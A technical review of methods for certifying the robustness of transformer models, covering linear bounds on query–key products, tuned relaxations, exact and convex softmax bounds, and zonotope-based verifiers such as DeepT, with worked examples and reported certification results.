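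- (q − l_q)(k − l_k) ≥ 0 gives qk ≥ l_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·l_k
- (u_q − q)(u_k − k) ≥ 0 gives qk ≥ u_k·q + u_q·k − u_q·u_k
- (q − l_q)(u_k − k) ≥ 0 gives qk ≤ u_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·u_k
- (u_q − q)(k − l_k) ≥ 0 gives qk ≤ l_k·q + u_q·k − u_q·l_k

Take q between 1 and 3 and k between −1 and 2. The lower planes are

L₁ = −q + k + 1,  L₂ = 2q + 3k − 6

and the upper planes are

U₁ = 2q + k − 2,  U₂ = −q + 3k + 3

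| Corner (q, k) | qk | L₁ | L₂ | U₁ | U₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −7 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| (3, −1) | −3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| (3, 2) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each plane is exact at three corners and along the two edges that join them. At the fourth corner it is off by 6, the product of the two widths. The average gap over the rectangle is 1.5 for all four planes.

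Intervals already give the exact range of qk alone, −3 to 6, so planes offer no advantage there, and L₂ on its own gives a lower limit of only −7. Planes help when q or k also affects the final result by another route, because the coefficients can then cancel. Which plane helps most depends on the other terms. The next table gives the lower limits each method finds for three expressions. Its last column uses the average of the two lower planes, 0.5q + 2k − 2.5.

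| Expression | True minimum | Intervals | L₁ | L₂ | Average of L₁ and L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qk + q | 0 | −2 | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| qk − 3k | −4 | −9 | −6 | −4 | −4 |
| qk − 0.5q − 2k | −2.5 | −8.5 | −5.5 | −5.5 | −2.5 |

L₁ is exact for the first expression and L₂ is exact for the second. For the third, each falls short by 3 but their average is exact, so no fixed choice is best for all three.

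### The first method for transformers

Shi and colleagues introduced these planes into transformer verification in 2020. They proved that L₁ and L₂ tie for the smallest average gap over the rectangle, as do U₁ and U₂. They used L₁ and U₁ for every product. This choice is arbitrary, because if the key were called the first factor and the query the second, the same rule would pick U₂ instead of U₁.

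An attention score is a sum of such products, 64 for each head in the main models of Shi and colleagues, so its bounds are the sums of the planes that bound the products. Softmax also requires a division. The corner argument fails for a quotient because the gap between the surface and a plane can be smallest inside the rectangle. Shi and colleagues therefore bound the reciprocal of the denominator first and treat the division as another product.

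Attention also increases the computation needed to propagate bounds backward. Each output position depends on every input position, so a purely backward calculation needs a separate coefficient matrix for every pair of positions. For a sentence of n tokens and a model with m steps, the number of matrices grows like m²n². Shi and colleagues avoid this by propagating bounds forward inside attention. They bound the queries, keys, scores, weights and outputs directly by linear functions of the perturbed embeddings, which are few when only one or two words vary. Outside attention, they propagate bounds backward only to the nearest attention layer, where they substitute its stored bounds in terms of the input. The number of matrices then grows like m²n.

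In principle, propagating bounds forward inside attention gives up some cancellation. To measure the loss, three versions were compared on smaller models, with one perturbed word and ℓ2 distance. On Yelp reviews, the average certified radius was 0.599 with forward propagation throughout, 0.947 with backward propagation throughout, and 0.946 with forward propagation inside attention and backward propagation elsewhere. The combined version took about a fifth as long as the fully backward one.

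The main experiments used models with one to three layers and four heads, trained from scratch on Yelp and on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). Shi and colleagues removed the variance from layer normalization to tighten the bounds. The table gives average ℓ2 radii for one perturbed word over ten sentences from each data set. "Nearest flip" is the distance to the closest vocabulary word that changes the prediction.

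| Data set | Layers | Intervals | Linear bounds | Nearest flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each added layer shrinks the radius by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2 with linear bounds and roughly 300 to 1,400 with intervals. The distance to the nearest flip hardly changes with depth, so much of the decline probably comes from the bounds rather than from the models becoming more fragile. When two words vary at once, the radii are smaller, at 0.290 for one layer and 0.035 for three on Yelp, and 0.229 and 0.083 on SST. Shi and colleagues left out large pre-trained models such as BERT because the techniques of the time could not bound them tightly.

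They also used the radii to rank words, reasoning that the prediction depends on words with small radii. SST includes human sentiment ratings for single words, which they used to score each word from 0 (neutral) to 2 (strongly positive or negative). They then picked the least important word in each of 100 sentences. The words picked by certified radius had an average score of 0.01, compared with 0.40 for those picked by gradient size. For the most important words, the averages were 0.57 and 0.47. So the radii are informative about the model even where they are well below the true values.

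### Tuning the planes

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, question the average gap as a criterion. A robustness proof succeeds or fails at the input where the correct label's lead is smallest, so the gap at that input is what matters, but that input isn't known in advance. They therefore give each plane an adjustable parameter and use gradient descent to search for the values that raise the final lower bound the most. Every permitted value gives a sound plane, so the bound remains valid even if a poor search leaves it loose.

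They propose two adjustable families, and both are easiest to compare after rescaling. Let s run from −1 to 1 as q crosses its range, and let t do the same for k. Then qk is a linear function of s and t plus a positive constant times st, so only st needs a bound. The two old lower planes become

st ≥ −(s + t) − 1  and  st ≥ (s + t) − 1

The simpler family consists of all weighted averages of the two:

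st ≥ α(s + t) − 1,  with α between −1 and 1

Setting α = −1 gives L₁, α = 1 gives L₂, and α = 0 gives their average. The average gap of a mixture is the weighted average of the original planes' average gaps, so every mixture scores the same as the original planes on the old criterion.

The other family starts from a curved bound. Since s² + t² is at most 2,

st = ((s + t)² − s² − t²)/2 ≥ (s + t)²/2 − 1

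This surface is convex, so every plane that touches it stays below it and is a valid lower bound on st. The plane that touches it where s + t = c is

st ≥ c(s + t) − c²/2 − 1,  with c between −2 and 2

The curved bound has a smaller average gap than any plane, but for a single product, some mixture is at least as tight as each of its tangent planes everywhere on the rectangle. If c is between −1 and 1, the mixture with α = c has the same slope as the tangent plane and lies higher by c²/2. If c is between 1 and 2, the mixture with α = 1 is higher by at least (c − 2)²/2 everywhere on the rectangle. The same reasoning applies to negative values of c and to the upper planes.

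Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, reach the mixtures by another route. At each point, the better of the two lower planes is the higher one, and a ReLU can express it:

max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁)

This is tighter than either plane but not linear. Carrying both planes through every product would multiply the number of cases exponentially. Liu and colleagues instead replace the ReLU with one of its lower lines, az with a between 0 and 1. The bound becomes

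L₁ + a(L₂ − L₁) = (1 − a)L₁ + aL₂

which is a mixture of the old planes, with α = 2a − 1. The upper planes again follow the same pattern. The two papers therefore search the same family, and they differ in how they choose the parameter.

Liu and colleagues' method, BuFFeT, has two versions. The optimized version adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent and stops as soon as the lower limit on the lead becomes positive. The rule-based version borrows a rule for ordinary ReLU neurons, setting a = 0 if the range of L₂ − L₁ extends further below zero than above it, and a = 1 if it extends further above.

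Over the full rectangle, this rule always ties. In rescaled terms, L₂ − L₁ is always a multiple of s + t, so its range is symmetric about zero. In the worked example, L₂ − L₁ = 3q + 2k − 7, which ranges from −6 to 6. Any gain from the rule-based version must therefore come from something the printed formulas do not specify, such as how the program breaks ties or whether it uses narrower ranges.

All these planes bound the product over every pair of q and k in the rectangle. When a token attends to itself, however, its query and key come from the same vector, so some pairs may be impossible. In the extreme case k = q, with both between −1 and 1, the product is q² and never falls below 0. L₁ and L₂ each give a lower bound of −3. The best mixture, α = 0, gives −1, which is the product at q = 1 and k = −1, a pair that cannot occur. Tuning α therefore tightens the bound from −3 to −1, but the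 gap between −1 and 0 remains because no plane in the family represents the dependency between q and k.

### What tuning gains

Huang and colleagues repeated the 2020 experiments on newly trained models of the same sizes, with 60 combinations of sentence and word position for Yelp and 50 for SST. The table gives average ℓ2 radii.

| Data set | Layers | Fixed planes | Tangent planes | Mixed planes | Gain from mixing |
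|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5% |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 5% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 9% |
| SST | 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST | 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2% |
| SST | 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3% |

The mixed planes had a larger average radius than the tangent planes for every model and norm, as expected from the algebra. The tangent planes did worse than the fixed ones on the one-layer SST model in all three norms, and slightly worse on the two-layer Yelp model in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms.

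The mixed planes don't always give the largest radius either. On the one-layer SST model with ℓ1 distance, the fixed planes did so in 22 of the 50 cases and the mixed planes in 21. The fixed planes are the α = −1 end of the mixed family, so a perfect search over α would give a radius at most negligibly smaller than theirs. But the search problem isn't convex, so gradient descent can stop at a poor solution. The search also starts at α ≈ −0.96 and uses a formula that approaches −1 without reaching it.

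In a separate test, Huang and colleagues tuned the planes to narrow the ranges inside three-layer models. The tuned planes' advantage over fixed planes grew from the first attention layer to the last. This is expected, because narrower ranges in one layer give smaller rectangles, and so tighter planes, in the next.

Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT against the fixed planes on ten models, with 140 tasks each. Each task perturbed one word within an ℓ1 ball. Eight of the models had one, two, three or six layers, and the other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer language model. With one layer, the methods performed about equally on SST, and BuFFeT was slightly ahead on Yelp. With six layers, BuFFeT's certified radius was up to 1.8 times that of the fixed planes for the rule-based version and up to 3.6 times for the optimized version. On TinyBERT, the largest improvement was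 about 2.7 times. These are the best cases among the tasks, so they aren't comparable with the average gains in the table above.

The rule-based version gave smaller radii than the fixed planes in a few tasks, on the six-layer Yelp model and on both TinyBERT models. The optimized version did so once, on the three-layer Yelp model. In one run that Liu and colleagues plot, the slopes start at random values and the first bound is much worse than the baseline's. The bound becomes positive after about 100 steps and exceeds the baseline's after about 600. In another run, the fixed planes fail to prove the property, while the optimized ones succeed after about 800 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the fixed planes in future work, which would avoid the early deficit. The search makes the optimized version roughly 30 to 100 times slower than the baseline.

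A smaller comparison indicates how much of the looseness comes from these products. On the three-layer SST model, Liu and colleagues fixed the radius and measured the certified lower limit on the correct label's lead. The average improvement, relative to the size of the baseline's limit, was 0.46% from tuning the product planes, 1.18% from tightening only the softmax bound, and 1.61% from doing both.

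## How tightly can softmax be bounded?

Softmax is harder to bound than a query–key product because each attention weight depends on every score in its row. For a row of K tokens with scores s₁ to s_K, write yⱼ = exp(sⱼ). The weight on token j is

aⱼ = yⱼ / (y₁ + … + y_K)

Raising the score sⱼ raises the weight aⱼ at the rate aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) and lowers every other weight aₖ at the rate aⱼaₖ. The weights always sum to one, so the total decrease in the other weights equals the increase in aⱼ. These rates change with the scores. The ranges of the two factors in a product form a rectangle with four corners, while the ranges of 32 scores form a box with 2³² corners, or about 4.3 billion.

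A verifier usually needs to bound a sum c₁a₁ + … + c_Ka_K rather than the individual attention weights aⱼ. Here cⱼ is the effect of attention to token j on the quantity we want to bound. At this stage the verifier often has only an interval for each score. The *score box* is the set of all combinations of scores within these intervals.

Take three tokens with coefficients (0, 1, 2), and let each y lie between 1 and 2, so that each score lies between 0 and 0.69. We want a lower limit on

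(y₂ + 2y₃) / (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

The true minimum is 0.75, at y = (2, 1, 1), where the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) showed in *Vertex-Softmax* how to find the minimum exactly and quickly for any number of tokens. Earlier methods return a number below it.

### One operation at a time

Shi and colleagues split softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and bounded each with straight lines or planes. DeepT, a verifier from 2021 that uses zonotopes, avoids the product by dividing through by yᵢ:

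aᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)), with the sum over j ≠ i

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the best features of the two versions as a baseline. The exponential and the reciprocal both curve upwards, so the chord between the endpoints lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. To bound a weight from below, the method uses chords to bound the denominator from above, then a tangent to bound the reciprocal from below.

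In the example, each score difference lies between −0.69 and 0.69. At the worst point, y = (2, 1, 1), the denominator is 4 for both token 2 and token 3, so each weight is 0.25. The chords raise the denominator to 4.25, which lowers the weight to 0.235. The tangent lowers the weight further to 0.163. The coefficients of the two tokens add up to 3, so the final bound is 0.49.

The tangent loses so much partly because the earlier step widens the range of the denominator, which determines where the tangent is best placed. The true range is 2 to 5, but the straight lines under the exponentials give 1.49 to 5. With the true range, the tangent would have given 0.207 instead of 0.163.

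### Keeping the curves

Wei and colleagues keep a curve wherever it gives a convex lower bound or a concave upper bound. An optimizer can still reliably minimize a convex lower bound, because it has no false minima, and can likewise maximize a concave upper bound. Their exponential–reciprocal bound keeps the chords but drops the tangent, which gives 3 × 0.235 = 0.706 in the example. They prove that it is never looser than the straight-line version, for upper or lower limits.

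Their other construction starts from the logarithm of the weight, sᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Its lower bound is

aᵢ ≥ exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ chord(sⱼ)

where chord(sⱼ) is the chord above exp(sⱼ). These chords span the range of one score rather than the range of a difference, which is twice as wide here. They are exact at every corner of the box, including the worst one, and the bound dips only slightly between corners, to 0.749. A variant measures all scores relative to the token with the largest one. This suits rows in which one token dominates, because the other exponentials then lie on the flat part of the curve.

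The log-sum-exp upper bound on softmax is always at least as tight as the exponential–reciprocal one, and its average error was about half as large in tests on random score boxes. For lower bounds, Wei and colleagues prove the same ordering only for two tokens. With more tokens, the exponential–reciprocal bound is sometimes tighter. For tokens that receive little attention, the older straight-line upper bound was at least ten times as loose as a constant bound.

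Backward bound propagation only works with linear bounds, so tangent planes replace the curved ones. With tangents at the middle of the score box, the two bounds in the example fall to 0.67 and 0.72. Both are still much better than 0.49, because the method takes a tangent only once, after combining the steps.

Wei and colleagues tested these planes on three image classifiers with attention, using 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. The table gives certified rates when each pixel may change by up to 5/256 of its range.

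| Network | Separate steps | Exponential–reciprocal | Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp, relative to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 67.8% | 79.2% | 73.8% | 81.2% |
| Medium | 30.0% | 62.4% | 69.2% | 71.6% |
| Large | 13.0% | 29.4% | 29.6% | 41.2% |

The gains were much smaller on a transformer that classifies film reviews. All four methods certified the same share at ε = 0.04, and at ε = 0.16 the best raised the share from 26.4% to 28.2%. Better softmax bounds help less when other steps cause most of the looseness.

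### One plane for the whole function

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) builds a plane for softmax directly, without the decomposition. For a lower bound on aᵢ, the plane equals aᵢ at the corner where aᵢ is smallest, with sᵢ at its lower limit and every other score at its upper limit. Its slope in each direction is the smaller of softmax's slope at that corner and its average slope along the edge of the box. The method computes each slope separately, so the work grows in proportion to the number of tokens rather than exponentially. In the three-token example, the planes give 0.75, the exact value.

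Their tests varied one word of a sentence and compared the certified radii with those from the method of Shi and colleagues. On SST, the average radii were 0–9% larger for three-layer models and 16–38% larger for six-layer models. On six-layer Yelp models, they were 1.45 to 2.91 times as large.

However, the printed formula is not sound in general. Suppose there are two tokens, with s₁ between 0 and 2 and s₂ between −2 and 0. The weight on token 1 is smallest, at 0.5, when both scores are 0. Moving either score to its other limit raises the weight to 0.88, an average of 0.19 per unit. The formula applies this rate to each score as it moves away from 0, so at s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −2 it gives a lower bound of 0.5 + 4 × 0.19 = 1.26. The true weight there is 0.98, and no attention weight can exceed 1.

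The slopes are wrong because the method measures each slope with the other score held at the starting corner. Once one score has moved, softmax is flatter, so moving the other adds less. The reported radii are guarantees only if the original code differs from the printed formula, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi say that code is not public.

### Making the weights sum to one

A simpler approach gives each weight its own interval. The lower limit on aⱼ combines the smallest yⱼ with the largest values of the others, and the upper limit does the reverse. In the example, every weight lies between 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 0.2 and 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. If the weights are treated as independent, the lower bound sets a₂ = a₃ = 0.2 and gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. But the weights must sum to one, so a₁ would have to be 0.6, which exceeds its upper limit of 0.5.

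The *simplex constraint* says that the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Shi and colleagues did not use it, but DeepT did. Minimizing a weighted sum under this constraint and the interval limits is a linear program, which a greedy procedure solves exactly, as Zhang and colleagues explain in their work on certified interpretability:

1. Set every weight to its lower limit. In the example this uses 0.6 of the total, leaving 0.4.
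2. Give as much of the remainder as possible to the token with the smallest coefficient. Token 1 takes 0.3 and reaches its upper limit of 0.5.
3. Continue with the next smallest coefficient. Token 2 takes the last 0.1.

The weights are now 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the bound is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

The greedy lower bound of 0.7 is looser than the log-sum-exp bound of 0.749, but neither method is always better. Because the weights sum to one, adding 10 to every coefficient raises the weighted sum by exactly 10. The greedy bound also rises by 10, to 10.7, but the log-sum-exp bound is below 10.4 because it treats each weight separately, and independent intervals give only 6.6. Intervals can match the greedy bound if we first subtract the right constant from the coefficients and then add it back to the result. For example, subtracting 1 from (0, 1, 2) leaves (−1, 0, 1), for which independent intervals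 give −0.3, and adding 1 back gives 0.7. By linear programming duality, such a constant always exists.

The constraint that attention weights sum to one can also help prove properties of the weights themselves. Suppose the weights of three tokens lie in the intervals 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4, and we want to prove that token 1 always receives more attention than token 2. The first two intervals both include 0.5, so they don't rule out a tie. But the three lower limits sum to one, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Zhang and colleagues built this extreme case to show that the constraint can turn a failed proof into a successful one. A verifier can also prove this property by comparing the scores directly, since softmax preserves their order. However, it does need the constraint to prove, for example, that a group of tokens always receives at least 30% of the attention.

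Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a two-layer encoder with eight numbers per token, averaging over three inputs. At ε = 0.01, the greedy bound cut the average width of the output bounds from 1.10 to 0.70. At ε = 0.1, it cut the width from 4,481 to 656, which is still too wide to be useful. A layer normalization constraint alone reduced the width to 8.3.

### Solving the softmax step exactly

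The greedy answer of 0.7 is still too low because no scores in the box produce its weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ratio a₁/a₃ is 2.5. This ratio equals y₁/y₃, which can't exceed 2. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi therefore minimize over the exponentiated scores directly:

R(y) = (c₁y₁ + … + c_Ky_K) / (y₁ + … + y_K)

with each yⱼ between Lⱼ and Uⱼ, the exponentials of its score limits.

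The first step of the proof shows that some corner of the box attains the minimum. Hold every coordinate fixed except yᵢ. Let D be the sum of the other y values and A the same sum weighted by their coefficients. Then

R = (cᵢyᵢ + A) / (yᵢ + D)

and its derivative with respect to yᵢ is (cᵢD − A)/(yᵢ + D)². The numerator does not contain yᵢ, so R either rises, falls or stays constant over the whole interval. We can therefore start from any minimum and push the coordinates to an endpoint one after another, without ever increasing R. The result is a corner.

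There are 2^K corners, but almost none of them need checking. Let ρ be the minimum value of R. For any y in the box,

R(y) − ρ = Σⱼ (cⱼ − ρ)yⱼ / Σⱼ yⱼ

The left side is never negative, and it is zero at a minimum. Since the denominator is positive, a minimum of R also minimizes Σⱼ (cⱼ − ρ)yⱼ. We can choose each coordinate in this sum separately, so yⱼ takes its upper limit if cⱼ is below ρ, its lower limit if cⱼ is above ρ, and either limit if cⱼ equals ρ.

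We don't know ρ in advance, but we know the pattern. After sorting the tokens by coefficient, some number m of them, starting with the smallest, have y at its upper limit, and the rest have y at its lower limit. Since m can be anything from 0 to K, there are K + 1 candidates. The example has four:

| Tokens at upper limit | y | R(y) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 1) | 3/3 = 1 |
| 1 | (2, 1, 1) | 3/4 = 0.75 |
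| 1 and 2 | (2, 2, 1) | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| all | (2, 2, 2) | 6/6 = 1 |

The smallest is 0.75, and only the coefficient 0 lies below it, as the argument requires.

Sorting takes time proportional to K log K. Running totals from each end of the sorted list then give each candidate's numerator and denominator in constant time, so the whole procedure also takes time proportional to K log K. Negating the coefficients, and then the result, gives an upper limit. In tests with up to 16 tokens, the procedure agreed with a search of all corners to within 5 × 10⁻⁷.

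### What exact softmax bounds certify

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi use this in a verifier they call Vertex-CROWN. It first runs CROWN to get the score intervals. The values vary too, so it replaces each coefficient with its lower limit over the perturbation set, which is sound because attention weights are never negative. It then solves each row of attention exactly and adds up the results.

Their main tests use small MNIST classifiers that cut each image into patches, which serve as tokens, and apply attention followed by a linear classifier. The binary task is to tell zeros from ones. The perturbation can change every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to ε. The rates cover only images that the model classifies correctly without perturbation.

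| Task | Tokens | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Binary | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Binary | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Binary | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The binary result at ε = 0.03 with 16 tokens is an average over three training runs, with up to 1,000 images each. The ten-digit results are weak in absolute terms. Certifying a ten-digit prediction requires ruling out nine wrong labels instead of one, and at ε = 0.02 the average lower bound on the correct label's lead is still −2.9.

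Gains shrink further when the attention layer sits in a full block with a residual connection and a feed-forward layer. For these models, the verifier computes both the CROWN bound and the new one and keeps the better one for each wrong label. On Fashion-MNIST clothing images, this raised the share of all test images certified at ε = 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0%, for a model with 70.8% ordinary accuracy. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.01, the share rose from 0.4% to 2.6%.

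The large gains on the binary task are measured against CROWN's ordinary softmax relaxation, which is not the best earlier one. A separate test on synthetic attention problems compares the exact solution with the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues. With four tokens, the exact solution raised the certified rate from 12.8% to 18.0%, but with 32 or more, neither method certified anything. The exact solution also narrowed the gap between the certified bound and the worst result an attack could find by 13% with four tokens and 20% with 128, so most of the gap remains even when the softmax step is exact.

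Tuning a relaxation can also certify more cases than bounding one step exactly. On a block with several attention heads and a residual connection, a version of CROWN that adjusts its relaxation slopes by gradient descent certified 41.0% of cases at ε = 0.03, compared with 33.7% for Vertex-CROWN. At ε = 0.05, however, the tuned version certified 6.7% and Vertex-CROWN 16.3%. In two smaller settings with 24 trials each, Vertex-CROWN certified 15 and 12 cases, the tuned version 12 and 6, and a branch-and-bound verifier limited to ten minutes per case 12 and 7.

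### What score intervals leave out

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that if a sound method's only inputs are the coefficients and the score intervals, its lower bound can't exceed the exact minimum over the score box. Some point in the box attains that minimum, and the inputs don't rule that point out, so the bound must hold there too. In the example, any such method that returned more than 0.75 would be unsound.

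One way past this limit is to shrink the box. If tighter bounds on the query–key products narrowed each y's range to between 1 and 1.5, the exact minimum would rise from 0.75 to 0.857. The tuned planes of Liu and colleagues tighten the query–key bounds without changing the softmax step.

Another way to tighten the bound is to keep the dependencies among scores. Suppose a change in the input always raises or lowers all three scores by the same amount. Each y may still range from 1 to 2, but the weights stay at one third and the weighted sum is exactly 1. The interval method has to allow for y = (2, 1, 1), which never occurs, so it can't improve on 0.75. Constrained polynomial zonotopes, which Zhang and colleagues use, can represent such relations. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) carries these relations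 through softmax itself, using polynomials that share noise symbols.

Scores can also depend on values, since both come from the same token vectors. Take two tokens, one with y = 1 and value 0, and the other with y between 1 and 2 and value y − 2. The second token's value is −1 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. An interval method pairs the lowest value, −1, with the highest weight, 2/3, and gives a lower bound of −0.67. But the weight is only 1/2 when the value is −1, and the true minimum is −0.5.

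Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured both losses on tiny networks where a dense grid search could approximate the true minimum. With one row of attention, the certified bound was 0.205 too low. Treating the scores as independent accounted for 0.048 of this, and replacing the values with their lower limits accounted for 0.157. With two rows and a residual connection, the bound was 0.379 too low. Treating the scores as independent accounted for 0.228, and the remaining 0.151 came from minimizing each row separately, as if the same input could be the worst case for both.

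## What do zonotopes preserve through attention and residual blocks?

Backward bounds start from one chosen quantity. A zonotope goes forward through the network once and describes every activation on the way, using a single list of noise symbols:

x = c + Ge

Here c holds the centres, e lists the symbols, and each column of the matrix G, called a generator, holds one symbol's weight in every coordinate of x. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example with x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = 2e₁ + e₂. Over the whole set, x₂ ranges from −3 to 3. Fixing e₁ at −1 makes x₁ = −1 and limits x₂ to between −3 and −1. A box with the same overall limits would still allow x₂ = 3 when x₁ = −1.

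### Exact steps and fresh symbols

An affine layer maps the zonotope c + Ge to (Wc + b) + (WG)e. The symbols stay the same, so the result is exact. A residual connection x + f(x) is also exact. The verifier adds the two centres and, for each symbol, the two coefficients. *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes and Its Applications in Formal Neural Network Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2024) distinguishes this exact addition from the Minkowski sum, which gives each set its own symbols. A Minkowski sum at a residual connection would be sound, but terms in x and f(x) could no longer cancel.

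Zonotopes give exact ranges at any depth for a network made only of affine layers and skip connections. All the looseness comes from the other steps, each of which adds new noise symbols. In *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, Winninger, Urban and Wei approximate a smooth convex function by the line midway between a tangent below the curve and a parallel line above it. Half the gap between those two lines is the coefficient of a new noise symbol.

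The narrowest band isn't always the best one. For exp(x) with x between −1 and 1, a slope of 1.18 gives the fresh symbol a weight of only 0.28, but the band dips to −0.19, and an exponential is never negative. This matters because softmax goes on to take the reciprocal of a sum of exponentials. If the range of that sum reaches zero, the reciprocal has no upper limit. With a slope of 1, the recipe gives

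exp(x) = x + 1.36 + 0.36e

where e is the fresh symbol. The band is wider, but its lower limit is exactly 0.

### DeepT

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, built the DeepT verifier on this arithmetic. Their *multi-norm zonotope* adds a second group of symbols for perturbation sets that are ℓ1 or ℓ2 balls:

x = c + Ap + Ge

Each symbol in e varies freely between −1 and 1, but the symbols in p are constrained jointly, because the norm of p is at most 1. Suppose the input lies in an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.01 and a quantity is the sum of 128 input coordinates. Enclosing the ball in a box would let the sum change by up to 1.28. The norm constraint limits the change to about 0.11, which is the true maximum.

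Attention also needs products of two forms. If q = q₀ + Σ qᵢeᵢ and k = k₀ + Σ kᵢeᵢ, then

qk = q₀k₀ + Σᵢ (q₀kᵢ + k₀qᵢ)eᵢ + Σᵢⱼ qᵢkⱼeᵢeⱼ

The constant and linear parts of the product of q and k fit into a zonotope unchanged. The remaining sum, which contains products of pairs of symbols, does not fit, so the verifier bounds it and replaces it with a new symbol. DeepT's fast version of this step multiplies the half-width of q by the half-width of k. Its more precise version first collects the terms that contain the same pair of symbols and uses the fact that a square eᵢ² lies between 0 and 1. The computation this version needs grows with the square of the number of symbols.

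The difference can be large when both factors contain the same symbols. For example, if q = e₁ + e₂ and k = e₁ − e₂, each has a half-width of 2, so the fast rule gives a range of −4 to 4. The precise rule cancels the two e₁e₂ terms, leaving e₁² − e₂² and the exact range of −1 to 1. The planes used in backward propagation can't give a lower bound above −4 here, however we tune them, because they don't account for the symbols that q and k share.

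DeepT also uses the fact that attention weights sum to one. Suppose two weights have the forms

a₁ = 0.5 + 0.2e₁ + 0.1e₂,  a₂ = 0.5 − 0.2e₁ + 0.2e₃

Their sum is 1 + 0.1e₂ + 0.2e₃. Since the true sum is always 1, e₃ must equal −0.5e₂. Substituting this gives a₂ = 0.5 − 0.2e₁ − 0.1e₂, which narrows the range of a₂ from 0.1–0.9 to 0.2–0.8. The two weights now sum to one wherever later layers use them together, so if both tokens have the value 10, the attention output is exactly 10, where before the substitution it ranged from 7 to 13.

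Bonaert and colleagues reported average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. They were the first to certify transformers on long texts in which any word may change to any of its synonyms. Trying every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. The baseline in the public code, eth-sri's *DeepT*, is the combined backward and forward method that Shi and colleagues published in 2020, so the factor of 28 is a comparison with fixed planes. It predates the tuned planes of 2026.

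### Keeping the products

A *polynomial zonotope* can contain products and powers of symbols, so it can keep eᵢeⱼ instead of replacing it with a new symbol. If x = e₁, then x · x is e₁², which lies between 0 and 1, whereas the best single mixed plane gave a lower bound of −1.

An ordinary zonotope with the precise rule also gives the range 0 to 1, but it must represent the square as 0.5 + 0.5e₂, where the new symbol e₂ has no link to x. Losing this link can loosen the bounds when attention compares scores. Suppose the query is x and two keys are x and 0.9x. The scores are x² and 0.9x², so their difference is 0.1x², which lies between 0 and 0.1. The ordinary zonotope uses a different new symbol for each product and gives a range of −0.9 to 1. The polynomial form subtracts 0.9e₁² from e₁² and gets the exact difference, 0.1e₁².

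Holding an exact polynomial is not the same as knowing its range. Tools usually bound each term separately, with even powers between 0 and 1 and everything else between −1 and 1. Ladner and Althoff show how much this can lose:

x₁ = 2 + e₁e₂⁴ − e₁e₂²

x₂ = 2 + 2e₁e₂⁴ + 3e₁e₂²

Term by term, x₁ ranges from 0 to 4, but the two terms nearly cancel and the true range is 1.75 to 2.25. Their remedy is to merge terms with similar exponents. Between −1 and 1, e₂⁴ and e₂² differ by at most 0.25, so we can replace the first with the second and add a fresh symbol for the error:

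x₁ = 2 + 0.25e₃

x₂ = 2 + 5e₁e₂² + 0.5e₃

The range of x₁ is now exact. The range of x₂ grows slightly, from between −3 and 7 to between −3.5 and 7.5.

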